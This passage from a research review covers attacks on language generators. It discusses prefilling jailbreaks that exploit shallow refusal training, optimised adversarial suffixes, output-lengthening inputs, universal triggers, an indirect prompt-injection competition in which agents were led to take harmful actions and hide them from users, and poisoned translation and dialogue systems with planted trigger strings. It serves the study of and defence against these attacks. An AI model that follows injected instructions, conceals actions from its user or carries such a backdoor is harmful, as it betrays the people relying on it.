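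The calculation assumes that every token is equally likely to be wrong, that errors are independent and that the model never recovers from one. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, dispute all of this. They cite a measurement in which only about 9% of tokens in natural text depended strongly on distant context, and they propose separate error rates for these key tokens and the rest:

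P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)^k · (1 − e_non)^(n−k)

Here n is the length of the text, k is the number of key tokens, and e_key and e_non are the two error rates.

Concentrating the errors on a few key tokens helps only if the number of those tokens grows more slowly than the length of the text. If a 1,000-token text has 90 key tokens, each wrong with probability 1/90, and the other tokens are always right, the chance of an error-free text is still 0.37. The chance would stay at 0.37 for a 10,000-token text if it also had only 90 key tokens. Arbuzov and colleagues call this slower growth a hypothesis and acknowledge that nobody has yet measured all the quantities in their formula on one benchmark.

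Errors also tend to cluster, because a model that makes one consequential mistake often keeps the text that follows consistent with it. Suppose texts contain one wrong token on average, but wrong tokens come in runs of ten. Then about 90% of texts contain no errors, and the rest are badly wrong.

Whether an error ruins the text also depends on the task. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) distinguishes exact matching, where one wrong token makes the output fail, from tasks where only the meaning counts. In tasks of the second kind, an error does permanent damage only once the text has committed to a meaning from which it can no longer reach the intended one. A wrong intermediate sum in a worked solution, unlike a wrong digit in a password, may therefore be harmless if the model later corrects it.

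The independence assumption can also make the calculation too optimistic. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) sketches a model in which earlier errors raise the risk of later ones, so that the failure probability at step t is roughly

q_t ≈ q · (1 + c)^(t−1)

where q is the failure probability without earlier errors and c is the influence of those errors. With q = 0.001 and c = 0.002, the risk at the thousandth step is about 0.7%, seven times the initial risk. These values are only illustrative, since the paper does not fit its model to data. On the theoretical side, *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) shows that this growth of errors is avoidable in principle, but that computationally efficient training can only partly prevent it when the model cannot represent the data exactly.

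A model limits the damage from an attack if it recovers partway through its output, for example by returning to a correct translation after a crafted input has caused errors, or by stopping halfway through writing harmful instructions. The attacker therefore needs the model to keep producing the wrong output.

### Why the first few tokens matter so much

Developers train chatbots to refuse harmful requests, and Qi and colleagues found that this training mainly changes the opening of the reply. On a set of 330 harmful requests, Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its replies with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The base model, which had no safety training, gave harmful replies 68.6% of the time, but only 2.1% of the time when the researchers supplied an apology and the start of a refusal as its first words. The base model had already learned from ordinary text that a reply that begins as a refusal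 usually continues as one, so safety training could produce refusals by changing little beyond the opening.

To see whether it had, they compared the next-token probabilities of the safety-trained and base models along harmful replies, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(v) · log(P(v) / Q(v))

The sum runs over all tokens v in the vocabulary, with P from the safety-trained model and Q from the base model. The divergence is zero when the two agree exactly. It was much higher over the first few tokens than later on, so once a harmful reply was under way, the safety-trained model continued it much as the base model would have.

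The product formula shows why an ordinary safety test misses this. Write h₁ for the first token of a harmful reply h and h_rest for the remaining tokens:

P(h | x) = P(h₁ | x) · P(h_rest | x, h₁)

If training pushes the first factor to zero, the product is zero, even if the second factor is 1. An attacker who can supply the opening skips the first factor. People who run an open model on their own computer can do this, as can users of services that let them write the start of a reply. Given the first five tokens of a harmful reply, Llama-2-7B-Chat produced harmful text 42.1% of the time. Given 40 tokens, it did so 57.0% of the time.

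Qi and colleagues propose training on recovery examples, in which a harmful reply starts and then breaks off into a refusal. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 256 sets of a harmful request, a harmful reply and a refusal, along with harmless requests to preserve its usefulness. The refusal came immediately half the time and after 1 to 100 harmful tokens the rest of the time. The attack success rate with 40 supplied tokens fell from 57.0% to 4.5%. The repeated-sampling attack's success rate fell from 54.9% to 11.3%, and that of an attack that adds an optimised string to the request fell from 36.5% to 18.4% on the same set of requests. The model's usefulness score dropped only from 51.8% to 49.5%. These results are good evidence that the shallowness was a cause of all three weaknesses, but the optimised-string attack still works 18% of the time, so it must have some other cause too.

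Shallow training is also easy to undo. Six steps of further training on 100 harmful examples raised the model's rate of harmful replies from 1.5% to 87.9%, and the largest changes were again in the first few tokens. With a penalty on changes to the first five tokens during this training, the harmful rate after a full run was 4.6%, compared with 88.9% without it. The penalty also cut the success rate of a backdoor in the same model, with the trigger present, from 90.9% to 10.9%.

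### What later work found

Young's explanation concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common kind of post-training that rewards a model for replies people prefer. Let h_t now be the harm to expect from the finished reply, given its first t tokens. Young proves that the training signal at position t is

Cov( h_t , ∇ log P(y_t | y₁, …, y_{t−1}) )

This is the covariance between the expected harm, h_t, and the direction of weight change that makes token t more likely. If the opening of a reply fully determines whether it is harmful, no later token changes h_t, and the covariance is zero from then on. Young concludes that shallow training is optimal for the usual objective and that better optimisation would not deepen it.

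That conclusion is a little stronger than the theorem supports. A network uses the same weights at every position, so weight changes driven by the opening tokens may also affect later tokens. Real replies also sometimes change course, although Young proves that the signal is weak wherever a token has little influence on harm.

Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, give an explanation that also covers training on example refusals. Tokens that the base model already predicts with near certainty produce almost no gradient, and most of a refusal becomes predictable after its opening. In two Llama base models, the probability of the next token rose sharply after the first few positions, but only to around 0.5, well short of the near certainty in their proof, so they claim support only for a softer version of it. *Rethinking Deep Alignment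 Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) also attributes the problem to gradients that concentrate on early tokens.

Lyu and colleagues found that models are also vulnerable after the opening of a reply. A short harmful passage inserted into the middle of a refusal could make the rest of the reply harmful, even after many tokens of refusal. The attacker must be able to edit a partly written reply, which most chatbot users cannot do. The result is compatible with Young's theorem, which concerns the replies a model would write itself. An attacker who writes part of the reply can put the model in situations that almost never occurred in training.

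Recovery examples work by adding some of those situations to training. Young analyses a penalty that has a similar effect and applies whenever the model fails to turn back towards a refusal. Past the point where harm is decided, the model's best response to a penalty of strength β is to add β to the log-odds of turning back. If the base model would turn back 1% of the time at a given point in the text, β = 5 raises that to about 60%.

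Tests on longer replies suggest that the original remedy has a limited range. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) began models' replies with up to thousands of tokens of harmful text. After 500 harmful tokens, models trained on recovery examples refused only about 40% of the time, though this was far better than the nearly 0% of ordinary models. Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model from Anthropic, refused less than 25% of the time after 100. The researchers then inserted the tokens that mark the start of the assistant's turn into the middle of the reply, which prompted the model to reassess it. This raised Claude Sonnet 4's refusal rate above 95%, even after 500 harmful tokens. In open models, a simple linear classifier reading the network's internal values at the inserted tokens could recognise harmful replies almost perfectly, so the information needed to stop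 was apparently present even while the network continued writing harmful text.

Several groups have since reported training with deeper effects:

- *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) finds that training in stages suppresses unsafe tokens 2.7 times as strongly at positions 20 to 100 as a standard method.
- *SAVeR²* (2026), on models that reason before answering, reports a KL divergence from the base model that stays high throughout replies to safety-related requests.
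- *ShallowDefend* (2026) has the model assess the conversation before it commits to a decision, and finds that the effect of training spreads over the assessment instead of concentrating on the first tokens.

A large divergence late in a reply shows only that training changed the model there. Even a large change might not stop an attack, so direct tests with harmful openings are better evidence.

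### Making the output too long

Output length gives attackers a target that classifiers mostly lack. A classifier does about the same computation for every input of a given size, but a generator runs once for each token it writes. It stops when it produces a special end token or reaches a limit set by the developer.

In *NMTSloth*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2022) searched for small changes to a sentence that delay a translation system's end token. They first checked the settings of public translation systems. Of the 1,400 with a stated limit, nearly 98% had a limit between 500 and 600 tokens, far more than most translations need. If a normal translation takes 20 tokens and the limit is 512, an input that pushes the system to its limit takes about 26 times as much computation.

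Adding the letter "b" to one word of a German sentence raised its translation time from 0.876 to 20.382 seconds. Across three translation systems, changing a single character or token increased response times by between 85% and 3,153%. On a mobile device, processing such inputs used over 30 times as much battery power as processing normal ones.

Feng, Han and colleagues (2022), in *LLMEffiChecker*, extended the attack to nine models, including one that writes code, and found average increases of 325% to 3,244%. They also developed a version for attackers who cannot see inside the model. It finds the most influential input words by experiment, without using gradients.

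A lower limit on output length would reduce the damage, but it would also cut off legitimate long outputs. Both groups propose checking inputs with a detector instead. Testing can easily miss the attacks because existing tests check for wrong translations, and in these experiments they did not find the inputs that cause long delays.

Data poisoning could exploit the same mechanism by training a model not to produce the end token when a trigger is present. Models that write out their reasoning before answering may also be vulnerable, since an attacker could lengthen the reasoning while leaving the answer correct. The measurements on translation models give little indication of how large either effect would be in a modern chatbot.

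### Deciding whether an attack worked

For a generator, the nearest equivalent of a changed label is any change in the output, which is almost worthless as a test of whether an attack succeeded. Cheng and colleagues report that their method always passes this test, but note that the changed word may be as unimportant as "the". For one of their attacks, they therefore set a stricter test, in which the new output must share no words with the original. Even this test can give the wrong result, because an input usually has many acceptable outputs. The same problem complicates the search for backdoors.

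BLEU, which Sun and colleagues use, gives partial credit for shared word sequences. In the policeman example, replacing "hilft" with "verhaftet" still leaves a BLEU score of about 78 against the original German sentence, counting sequences of up to four words and treating the comma as a word. That seems high for a translation in which the police arrest the people they were helping. A good paraphrase can score much lower. In *Neural Machine Translation Quality and Post-Editing Performance* (Zouhar, Tamchyna and colleagues, 2021), more than 30 professional translators corrected machine translations from English into Czech, and BLEU did not reliably predict how long they took or how good the final text was. BLEU is most useful when the attacker wants one particular sentence and close copies of it count as successes.

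Searching for keywords takes little effort and is easy to repeat. It works well when the word itself is the harm, such as a slur or a wrong account number, but it cannot distinguish "the police arrested the protesters" from "the police did not arrest the protesters". Zhang and colleagues counted refusals by looking for phrases like "I cannot" in the 50 tokens after the supplied text. This method would miss refusals in unusual wording and would count replies that apologised and then complied as refusals.

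Perplexity is the inverse of the average probability per token, with the average taken as a geometric mean:

perplexity = exp( −(1/T) · Σ log P(y_t | x, y₁, …, y_{t−1}) )

Perplexity can reveal gibberish, but fluent harmful text scores as well as fluent harmless text. Because perplexity is an average over all tokens, a single unlikely word also barely changes it. If all 100 tokens of a text have a probability of 0.5, its perplexity is 2, and replacing one with a token of probability 0.001 raises it only to 2.13. Arbuzov and colleagues cite a study in which perplexity on key tokens, 9% of the total, correlated almost perfectly with performance on long-text tasks (−0.96), while perplexity on the other tokens had practically no correlation. Perplexity is therefore more useful for judging whether an attack would be noticed than whether it succeeded.

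Many recent studies use another language model as the judge. Qi and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4 decide whether each reply was harmful. Such a judge can account for negation and paraphrase, and can recognise a reply that refuses at first and then complies. But it also makes mistakes, which matter most when successful attacks are rare. If a judge wrongly flags 2% of harmless replies, independently each time, a test with 32 attempts per request will record a success for 48% of requests even if the tested model never gives a harmful reply.

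## Experiments with crafted inputs to language generators

### Spelling mistakes in translation

In 2017, ordinary spelling mistakes could ruin a machine translation. Belinkov and Bisk (2017), in *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, gave misspelt French, German and Czech to systems that translate into English. They collected real mistakes from sources such as Wikipedia edits and language learners' essays, and used them to replace every word in the test text that had a recorded misspelling, which was 40–51% of the words. This cut the German BLEU score of Nematus, a leading system of the time, from 34.2 to 10.7. Swapping two neighbouring letters in every word of four or more letters cut it to 3.4.

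Google Translate's score on German fell from 38.7 to 18.6 with the real mistakes, and correcting the text with Google's spelling checker before translation recovered only about a third of the loss. By contrast, a German speaker easily translated a scrambled sentence that all three research systems failed to translate. That was one person and one sentence, but most people know from experience that they can read text despite typing errors.

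The experiment tests how a system copes with random errors, rather than with crafted inputs, where someone chooses the errors for the damage they would do. A system that fails this test will presumably do worse against crafted inputs. Training on misspelt text helped, but often only with the kind of error in the training data. Training one French system on keyboard slips raised its score on text with keyboard slips from 4.3 to 29.8, but its score on text with real mistakes only from 12.6 to 13.2.

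This result holds much less well for newer systems. Peters and Martins (2024), in *Did Translation Models Get More Robust Without Anyone Even Noticing?*, tested newer systems on text with similar errors and scored the translations with COMET, a learned measure of quality. For English into German, they estimated that swapping two letters in every word would lower the score of a small, older type of system by 74 points, from 85. NLLB, a large model that translates between 202 languages, would lose 22 points, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 would lose only 4. None of the openly available models they tested used a technique designed for robustness.

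Size doesn't fully explain the improvement. A multilingual model with 1.2 billion weights degraded nearly as much as the small systems, while a version of NLLB with 1.3 billion did far better. The improvement is also uneven across languages. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025) reports that two families of open models handle misspelt English better than misspelt text in other languages, particularly those with little training data and a non-Latin script, such as Armenian and Georgian.

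### Seq2Sick

An attacker can look for the few changes that do the most damage. Cheng and colleagues built Seq2Sick to find such changes for translation and summarisation systems. Its keyword attack forces chosen words into the output, and a second attack tries to replace the original word at every position of the output. If s_t is the word that originally stood at position t, and z_t(y) is the model's score for the word y there, the second attack minimises

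L = sum over t of max{ −ε, z_t(s_t) − max over y ≠ s_t of z_t(y) }

As in the keyword attack, a term becomes negative once the attack succeeds at that position, and the margin ε stops the attack from optimizing that position further.

Because the loss compares the outputs position by position, an output that shifts the same words by one position also passes the test. In one published success, the summary "asia 's leaders are a man of the world" became "a vision for the world", which keeps three of the original words. The test is looser than banning all the original words, but much stricter than requiring a single changed word.

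The input is harder to deal with than the output, because the best change to a word's vector, the list of numbers that stands for it, will almost never lead to a real word. When Cheng and colleagues let the attack move freely and looked up the nearest real words only at the end, all 100 keyword attacks that they tried on one dataset failed. Seq2Sick instead moves back to real words after every step. The full quantity it minimises is

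L(X + δ) + λ₁ · Σ ‖δᵢ‖ + λ₂ · Σ min over w of ‖xᵢ + δᵢ − w‖

X is the original sentence, xᵢ is the vector of its i-th word, δᵢ is the change to that vector, and w ranges over the vectors of all real words. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ weight the two penalties.

The λ₁ term, a group lasso, keeps the number of changed words low. It penalizes the size of each vector's change without squaring it, so the best change for most words is exactly zero. The more common squared penalty is almost zero for very small changes, so the attack would change every vector a little and most words would end up replaced. The λ₂ term keeps the search close to real words, since a step that ends far from any of them can lose its effect when the attack moves back to the nearest one.

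The researchers attacked a summarisation system with 2,124 news sentences from three collections, and an English–German translation system with 500 image captions from the Multi30k collection. The news sentences averaged 30 to 36 words and the captions 11.5. The table gives the success rates, with the average number of changed input words in brackets.

| Aim | Gigaword (summaries) | DUC2003 (summaries) | DUC2004 (summaries) | Multi30k (translation) |
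|---|---|---|---|---|
| New word at every position | 86.0% (2.2) | 85.2% (2.9) | 84.2% (2.5) | 89.4% (3.5) |
| One keyword | 99.8% (2.0) | 99.6% (2.3) | 99.6% (2.2) | 100.0% (1.8) |
| Two keywords | 96.5% (5.0) | 87.6% (5.6) | 87.8% (5.1) | 91.0% (4.0) |
| Three keywords | 43.0% (8.9) | 38.3% (9.4) | 37.4% (9.3) | 69.6% (5.3) |

Changing two words in a 30-word sentence is a small edit, but changing 5.3 words in an 11.5-word caption alters nearly half of it. The altered sentences are also less natural. On DUC2003, average perplexity rose from 102 for the original sentences to 160 with the one-keyword attack and 352 with the two-keyword attack.

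It is more doubtful that the altered sentences keep their meaning. Cheng and colleagues ran 500 of them through a sentiment classifier and found that only 2.2% changed sentiment. They take this as proof that the meaning survived in nearly all cases, but a sentence can keep its sentiment and lose its meaning completely. In one of their examples, the attack aimed to get "police arrest" into the summary of a sentence about food shortages in North Korea. It changed "korea" to "detectives" and "entering" to "apprehended". A summary of the garbled sentence could then reasonably mention police and an arrest, and a person might have written something similar. The researchers also note that the inserted words tend to occur alongside the target keywords in the training data.

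The researchers also conclude that these generators are more robust than image classifiers, which counts against the argument from fragile classifiers. Attackers can make an image classifier give a chosen label almost 100% of the time with changes nobody can see, whereas a reader can spot even one altered word in text. It was also hard to turn a generator's whole output into one particular sentence, and the researchers suspect that some sentences are impossible to produce. They attribute the difference to the discrete input and the enormous number of possible outputs.

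The claim about visibility is well supported, since every successful attack replaced at least one whole word. The rest of the comparison has weaker support, because the researchers did not measure both kinds of model on a common scale and their one-keyword attack succeeded about as often as attacks on image classifiers do. The failures with three keywords might also come from limits of the search, and a better attack could succeed more often against the same model.

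Both systems used an older network design. The one-keyword attack's success rate was 17% lower against a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language generators. This suggests that the high rates in the table do not apply directly to later systems, although the difference is not large.

### Universal triggers

Seq2Sick needs a new search for every sentence. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) looked for short sequences of tokens that push a model towards a chosen kind of output whatever text follows them. They called these sequences universal triggers, an unfortunate name because they have nothing to do with backdoors. The attacker finds the sequence by searching the finished model, without tampering with the training data.

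The researchers first attacked classifiers that decide whether one sentence follows from another. Adding a single word cut accuracy from about 90% to below 2% on pairs where the second sentence does follow, even for a classifier they had not used to find the word. Most of the words that worked best happened to be common in contradictory sentences in the training data. This fits the account of Ilyas and colleagues, in which a classifier relies on any pattern that predicts the label, though people can see these patterns, unlike the faint textures in photographs. Such word associations explained only part of the effect of attacks on systems that answer questions about a paragraph.

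The researchers tried to make GPT-2, an early language generator from OpenAI, produce racist text. No single reply could follow naturally from every possible input, so they aimed for content similar to a set of just 30 racist sentences instead of one exact output. When given a nonsensical trigger of six tokens, GPT-2 produced an explicitly racist statement in 63 of 100 samples. The trigger included the name of a racial group, but that name alone produced such statements in only 2% of samples. The same trigger produced them in 58% of samples from a version of GPT-2 about three times as large.

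These results show that a fixed string can control the subject and tone of a generator's output. They are weaker evidence about safety, since GPT-2's developers had trained it to continue text from the web, some of which is racist, and had not trained it to refuse anything.

### Attacks on aligned chat models

By 2023, developers were training chatbots to refuse harmful requests, and researchers were testing whether optimised inputs could defeat this training. In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) tried two of the best text attacks then available. They let each attack control up to 30 tokens and counted it as successful if the model wrote a chosen toxic word or phrase. With the adversarial tokens placed after the question, the better attack succeeded 84% of the time on GPT-2 and 61% on LLaMA, a Meta model with no safety training. On Vicuna,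 a version of LLaMA with such training, it succeeded 8% of the time.

That could mean that safety training works or that the attacks were weak. To find out, the researchers prepared problems with known solutions. They fed GPT-2 huge numbers of token sequences until some made it produce an unlikely next token, then tested whether the attacks could find any input with the same effect. The better attack solved 11% of these problems and the other 3%. Even with ten times as many tokens, the better attack solved only 31%. A failed text attack was therefore poor evidence that a model was robust, and the same doubt applies to the failures of Seq2Sick.

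By contrast, attacks on chat models that also accept images succeeded 100% of the time on all four models tested. An attacker can adjust an image's pixels gradually, as in attacks on image classifiers. The researchers set no limit on how much an image could change, but small changes were enough.

This comparison helps separate the two reasons Cheng and colleagues gave for the robustness of generators. The chat models wrote text in both experiments, which differed mainly in the input the attacker could use. If the huge number of possible outputs were a strong protection, it should also have protected the models against altered images. So most of the difficulty in attacking through text seems to come from the discrete input. However, the models were fairly small, and the attacker only needed a short toxic phrase near the start of the reply, which is far easier to produce than one exact document.

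Carlini and colleagues conjectured that a better search method would also break aligned models through text alone. A month later, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) reported such a method in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. They used gradients to search for a string that a user could append to many different harmful requests. They optimized the string only to make the model begin by agreeing to the request, because the first few tokens influence the rest of the response.

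The attack made Vicuna produce 99 of 100 harmful behaviours. In a separate test, it produced 88 of 100 harmful strings exactly, compared with 25 for the best earlier method. The researchers had full access to Vicuna, but the crafted inputs also worked on commercial chatbots whose weights they could not see. Success rates were up to 84% for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, 66% for Google's PaLM-2 and 2.1% for Anthropic's Claude.

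This confirmed the conjecture for models of that period, though the results varied widely by model, from 84% to 2.1%. Zou and colleagues suggest that the strings worked well on the OpenAI models because Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's outputs. If so, the high figures are partly due to the similarity between Vicuna and those models, much as adversarial images transfer best between classifiers that have learned the same patterns.

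### Prompt injection of recent agents

Users can attack a chatbot by adding a strange string to their own requests. Outsiders can attack agents too, because agents read emails, web pages and code that strangers have written. The largest recent measurement of these outside attacks comes from a public competition that the security company Gray Swan ran with AI developers and the UK and US governments' AI institutes. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports the results for 13 models, mostly from 2025.

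In a typical scenario, a user asks an agent to check for urgent emails. The attacker controls the text of one marketing email and must use it to make the agent mark a message about a contract deadline as read and omit that message from its summary. In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and its final answer gave the user no sign of it. A program checked the action, and a separate judge scored the answer.

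Over three weeks, 464 participants made 271,588 attempts, of which 8,648 (about 3.2%) succeeded. Some attempts succeeded against every model, with success rates ranging from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The success rate was 4.8% against agents that call software tools, 3.1% against those that operate a computer through its screen, and 2.5% against those that write code.

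Requiring concealment lowers these figures considerably. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and in about half of those its answer also passed the second judge. By the same calculation, Claude Opus 4.5 took the harmful action in about 2% of attempts. An attacker who only wants a payment to go through may not care whether the user notices afterwards.

A developer also can't infer from a per-attempt success rate how likely a determined attacker is to succeed. Participants made about 12,000 attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 across 37 scenarios. If they had spread the attempts evenly and each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, they should have succeeded at least once in about 30 scenarios. They succeeded in only 13, so some scenarios were probably much easier than average, while no one succeeded in the others. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro, participants succeeded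 in all 37.

Other choices of what to count change the numbers even more. Dziemian and colleagues took 2,679 attacks that had each worked on at least one model and reran them on all the models. The success rate against Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 8.5% to 45%, and the rate against Claude Opus 4.5 rose from 0.5% to 2.5%. The rate against Gemini 3 Pro, a newer model that had not been in the competition, was 16%. Attacks that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44–81% of the time, but none of those that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL, an open model from Alibaba, worked on Claude Opus 4.5.

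The researchers call their results an upper bound on how vulnerable the agents are in a single turn, because participants could see the whole conversation and knew which action to aim for, while most real attackers would have to guess. But more skilled or persistent attackers could exceed these results under the same conditions. Most of the models also ran with step-by-step reasoning switched off. In one model tested both ways, reasoning lowered the success rate of the repeated attacks from 35% to 30%.

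More capable models were not reliably harder to attack. The correlation between attack success and scores on a test of difficult science questions was −0.31, which is not statistically significant with 13 models. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Moonshot's Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on that test, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% of the time against Kimi. The researchers think a developer's training methods matter more than a model's general ability.

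Two benchmarks cover some newer models:

- *INFUSE* (2026) reports that attacks succeeded 19.6% of the time on average when a language model judged the outcome, and 15.4% by a rule-based check. The rates by the first measure ranged up to 41.9%, for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Preview. Claude Haiku 4.5's was 8.4%, compared with 1.3% in the competition.
- *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) tested five models on artificial compliance documents with hidden instructions. Average success was 10.7% on Claude Sonnet 5, 55.8% on GPT-4o, and between 83.8% and 89.7% on three small open models. On Claude Sonnet 5, four types of attack succeeded at most 5% of the time, so at least one other type must have done much better than the average.

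The two figures for Claude Haiku 4.5 do not necessarily conflict, because the competition counted every exploratory try, including many that participants never submitted for judging, and usually required concealment. *INFUSE* also reports that Claude Haiku 4.5's score for completing the user's actual task fell from 75.0% to 52.6% under attack. An injected instruction can therefore disrupt an agent's work far more often than it takes control, and attack success rates do not measure that disruption.

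The small open models in the compliance test are both smaller and older than Claude Sonnet 5, so the gap does not show that open models are inherently weaker. The best recent models appear to resist most injected instructions, but none of those tested appears to resist all of them. Such results go out of date quickly, and the organisers now repeat the competition with new scenarios. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the developer Reflection, lists five more rounds between early 2026 and August of that year.

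### Whether these failures are adversarial examples

Carlini and colleagues define an adversarial example broadly as any input that an adversary designs to make a network behave incorrectly. All the attacks from Seq2Sick onwards meet this definition. Few meet the narrower definition, in which a person sees no relevant difference between the original input and the altered one. However, most of the theory and much of the evidence on classifiers concern changes of this narrower kind.

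Prompt injection fits the narrower definition worst. A generator whose output changed only when a person would see a relevant difference in the input could still follow an instruction in a stranger's email to forward the user's messages, because that instruction is an obvious difference. Generators are vulnerable because they receive the user's request and the email as one sequence of tokens, with no firm boundary between instructions and data. An image classifier has no comparable problem, because it doesn't treat anything in a photograph as an instruction.

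Persuasive jailbreaks also differ from altered photographs. Developers train a chatbot to be helpful and to refuse harmful requests, and a prompt that presents a harmful request as research or as a film role makes these goals conflict. Carlini and colleagues call this social engineering and distinguish it from their own optimised inputs, which usually make no sense to a reader. The most successful strategies in the prompt injection competition were similar, and included giving the agent fake reasoning, telling it to stop thinking critically, and promising rewards or threatening punishment. Some of these tricks also work on people, whereas changing a few pixels in a photograph of a stop sign does not make people mistake it for a speed limit sign.

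There is a fairly good case that attacks on language generators and adversarial images have at least partly the same cause. The strings found by Zou and colleagues look like gibberish, but like adversarial images, they came from a gradient-guided search and transferred between models. Wallace and colleagues chose replacement tokens with a linear approximation of the model's error, which is the idea behind the one-step attack of Goodfellow and colleagues. In the image attacks on chat models, a standard method from computer vision produced the same kind of forbidden text that people obtain with clever prompts, which suggests that the causes are not entirely different.

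Some hand-written attacks also behave like universal triggers. In the competition, 63 successful attacks used nearly the same template, which presented the conversation as a simulation with its own control panel. With minimal changes, the template worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Dziemian and colleagues infer a weakness in something the models share, such as the way developers train them to follow instructions. Other participants imitated the formatting that separates a user's words from the assistant's. A human assistant would probably ignore such formatting, so these attacks exploit the missing boundary rather than persuade in the ordinary sense.

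Transfer between models is weaker evidence of a common cause than it may seem, though, because a convincing phishing email also works on many people, and we don't attribute its success to small changes adding up across thousands of inputs.

Qi and colleagues provide better evidence: training on recovery examples made both optimised strings and simpler attacks less effective. But these attacks share a cause, shallow refusal training, that doesn't apply to image classifiers, which write no replies and so have no refusals to bypass. This shared cause connects the attacks on generators with each other, but gives no reason to expect them from the failures of classifiers.

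The evidence on classifiers therefore applies best to altered images and optimised strings, where the method of attack is nearly the same. It gives little reason to predict prompt injection, which researchers have had to demonstrate by attacking agents directly. Someone could test whether the two are connected by hardening a model against optimised strings alone, then measuring whether injected instructions in plain language succeed less often. If their success rate hardly changed, that would be strong evidence for treating optimised strings and prompt injection as separate problems.

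## Experiments with poisoned translation and dialogue systems

After Gu and colleagues planted backdoors in image classifiers, several groups tried the same between 2020 and 2022 with systems that translate, converse, complete code or summarise news. Later work on large language models is larger in scale, but these experiments already show how a backdoor in a generator can differ from one in a classifier.

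### One fixed sentence

Sun and colleagues trained their systems on a mixture of clean pairs (x′, y′) and attacked pairs (x″, y″). In an attacked pair, x″ is an ordinary input with a trigger inserted, and y″ is the output the attacker wants. Training looks for the weights θ that maximise

λ · Σ log p(y′ | x′; θ) + (1 − λ) · Σ log p(y″ | x″; θ)

The first sum runs over the clean pairs and the second over the attacked ones, and λ sets their relative weight. An attacker who can only add data does not choose λ, because ordinary training weights every pair equally (λ = ½). She can only vary how many pairs she adds.

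The researchers used two English-to-German translation datasets, IWSLT (153,000 training pairs) and WMT (3.9 million). To attack a pair, they inserted one of five strings ("cf", "mn", "bb", "tq" or "mb") at a random place in the English sentence and replaced the German translation with "you are attacked." They varied the ratio of attacked to clean pairs.

The smallest ratio tested was 0.01, or about 1,530 attacked pairs on IWSLT. At that ratio, outputs for inputs containing a trigger had a BLEU score of 90.19 against the malicious sentence (the attack score), while BLEU on clean sentences hardly changed, from 28.78 to 28.74. At a ratio of 0.5, the attack score reached 100, which means the system wrote exactly the malicious sentence every time. On WMT, a ratio of 0.01 meant about 39,000 attacked pairs and gave an attack score of 97.1.

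This is about the easiest backdoor a generator could learn. The output is always the same four tokens (counting the full stop) and is unrelated to the rest of the input, so the system only has to detect the trigger, as a classifier would, and produce a fixed string. The result is good evidence that a translation system can learn a backdoor without getting noticeably worse at translation, but it is little evidence about backdoors whose outputs have to fit their context.

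### Abuse that varies

The dialogue experiment is closer to the shop chatbot in the paper's introduction. The researchers searched film subtitles for lines that drew different replies in different films. They kept a line if at least one reply contained a word from a dictionary of hate speech and at least one did not. They paired the clean reply with the original line and the offensive reply with the same line plus a trigger. This produced 41 million pairs of each kind, with 134,436 distinct offensive replies.

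The dictionary is a rough guide to what is offensive. In one published example, the "malicious" reply seems to be an offer of a cigarette, using a British slang word that is also a slur.

The scores look very different from those for translation:

| Attacked pairs per clean pair | IWSLT: clean BLEU | IWSLT: attack BLEU | Dialogue: clean BLEU | Dialogue: attack BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 28.78 | 0 | 1.86 | 0 |
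| 0.01 | 28.74 | 90.19 | 1.82 | 0.27 |
| 0.05 | 28.55 | 98.76 | 1.52 | 1.58 |
| 0.5 | 28.31 | 100 | 1.25 | 4.13 |
| 1 | 28.29 | 100 | 1.03 | 5.61 |

BLEU is nearly useless here, so an attack score of 4.13, though far below 100, does not mean the attack failed. BLEU compares the system's reply with the one offensive reply in the test data, and the 2,000 test lines have 1,831 different offensive replies. A system that insulted the user every time in its own words could still score close to zero. For the same reason, an unpoisoned system scores only 1.86 on ordinary replies. At a ratio of 0.5, the poisoned system matches the offensive replies better than the clean ones.

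A count of offensive replies would have been more informative, and the researchers already had the dictionary for it. *A Survey on Backdoor Attack and Defense in Natural Language Processing* (Sheng, Han and colleagues, 2022) describes the share of replies containing toxic language as a measure of such attacks on language models. Without that count, the table doesn't show how often the poisoned dialogue system was abusive.

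Varied abuse is also harder to learn than a fixed sentence. In the fixed-sentence attack, every attacked pair trains the system to produce the same four tokens, whereas here each pair has a different reply, and the system has to learn what the replies have in common. The varied attack did more damage to ordinary conversation, too. Clean BLEU fell by a third at a ratio of 0.5, although the scores are so low that it is hard to say whether users would notice. That ratio requires about 20 million attacked pairs, far more than an outsider could plausibly insert into anyone's training data.

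### Poison in web text

In *A Targeted Attack on Black-Box Neural Machine Translation with Parallel Data Poisoning*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2020) assumed that the attacker knows nothing about the translation system and can only publish web pages that its developer might collect. Their triggers were ordinary phrases. One attack made a German–English system translate the German for "help refugees" as "stop refugees", and another turned "immigrant" into "illegal immigrant".

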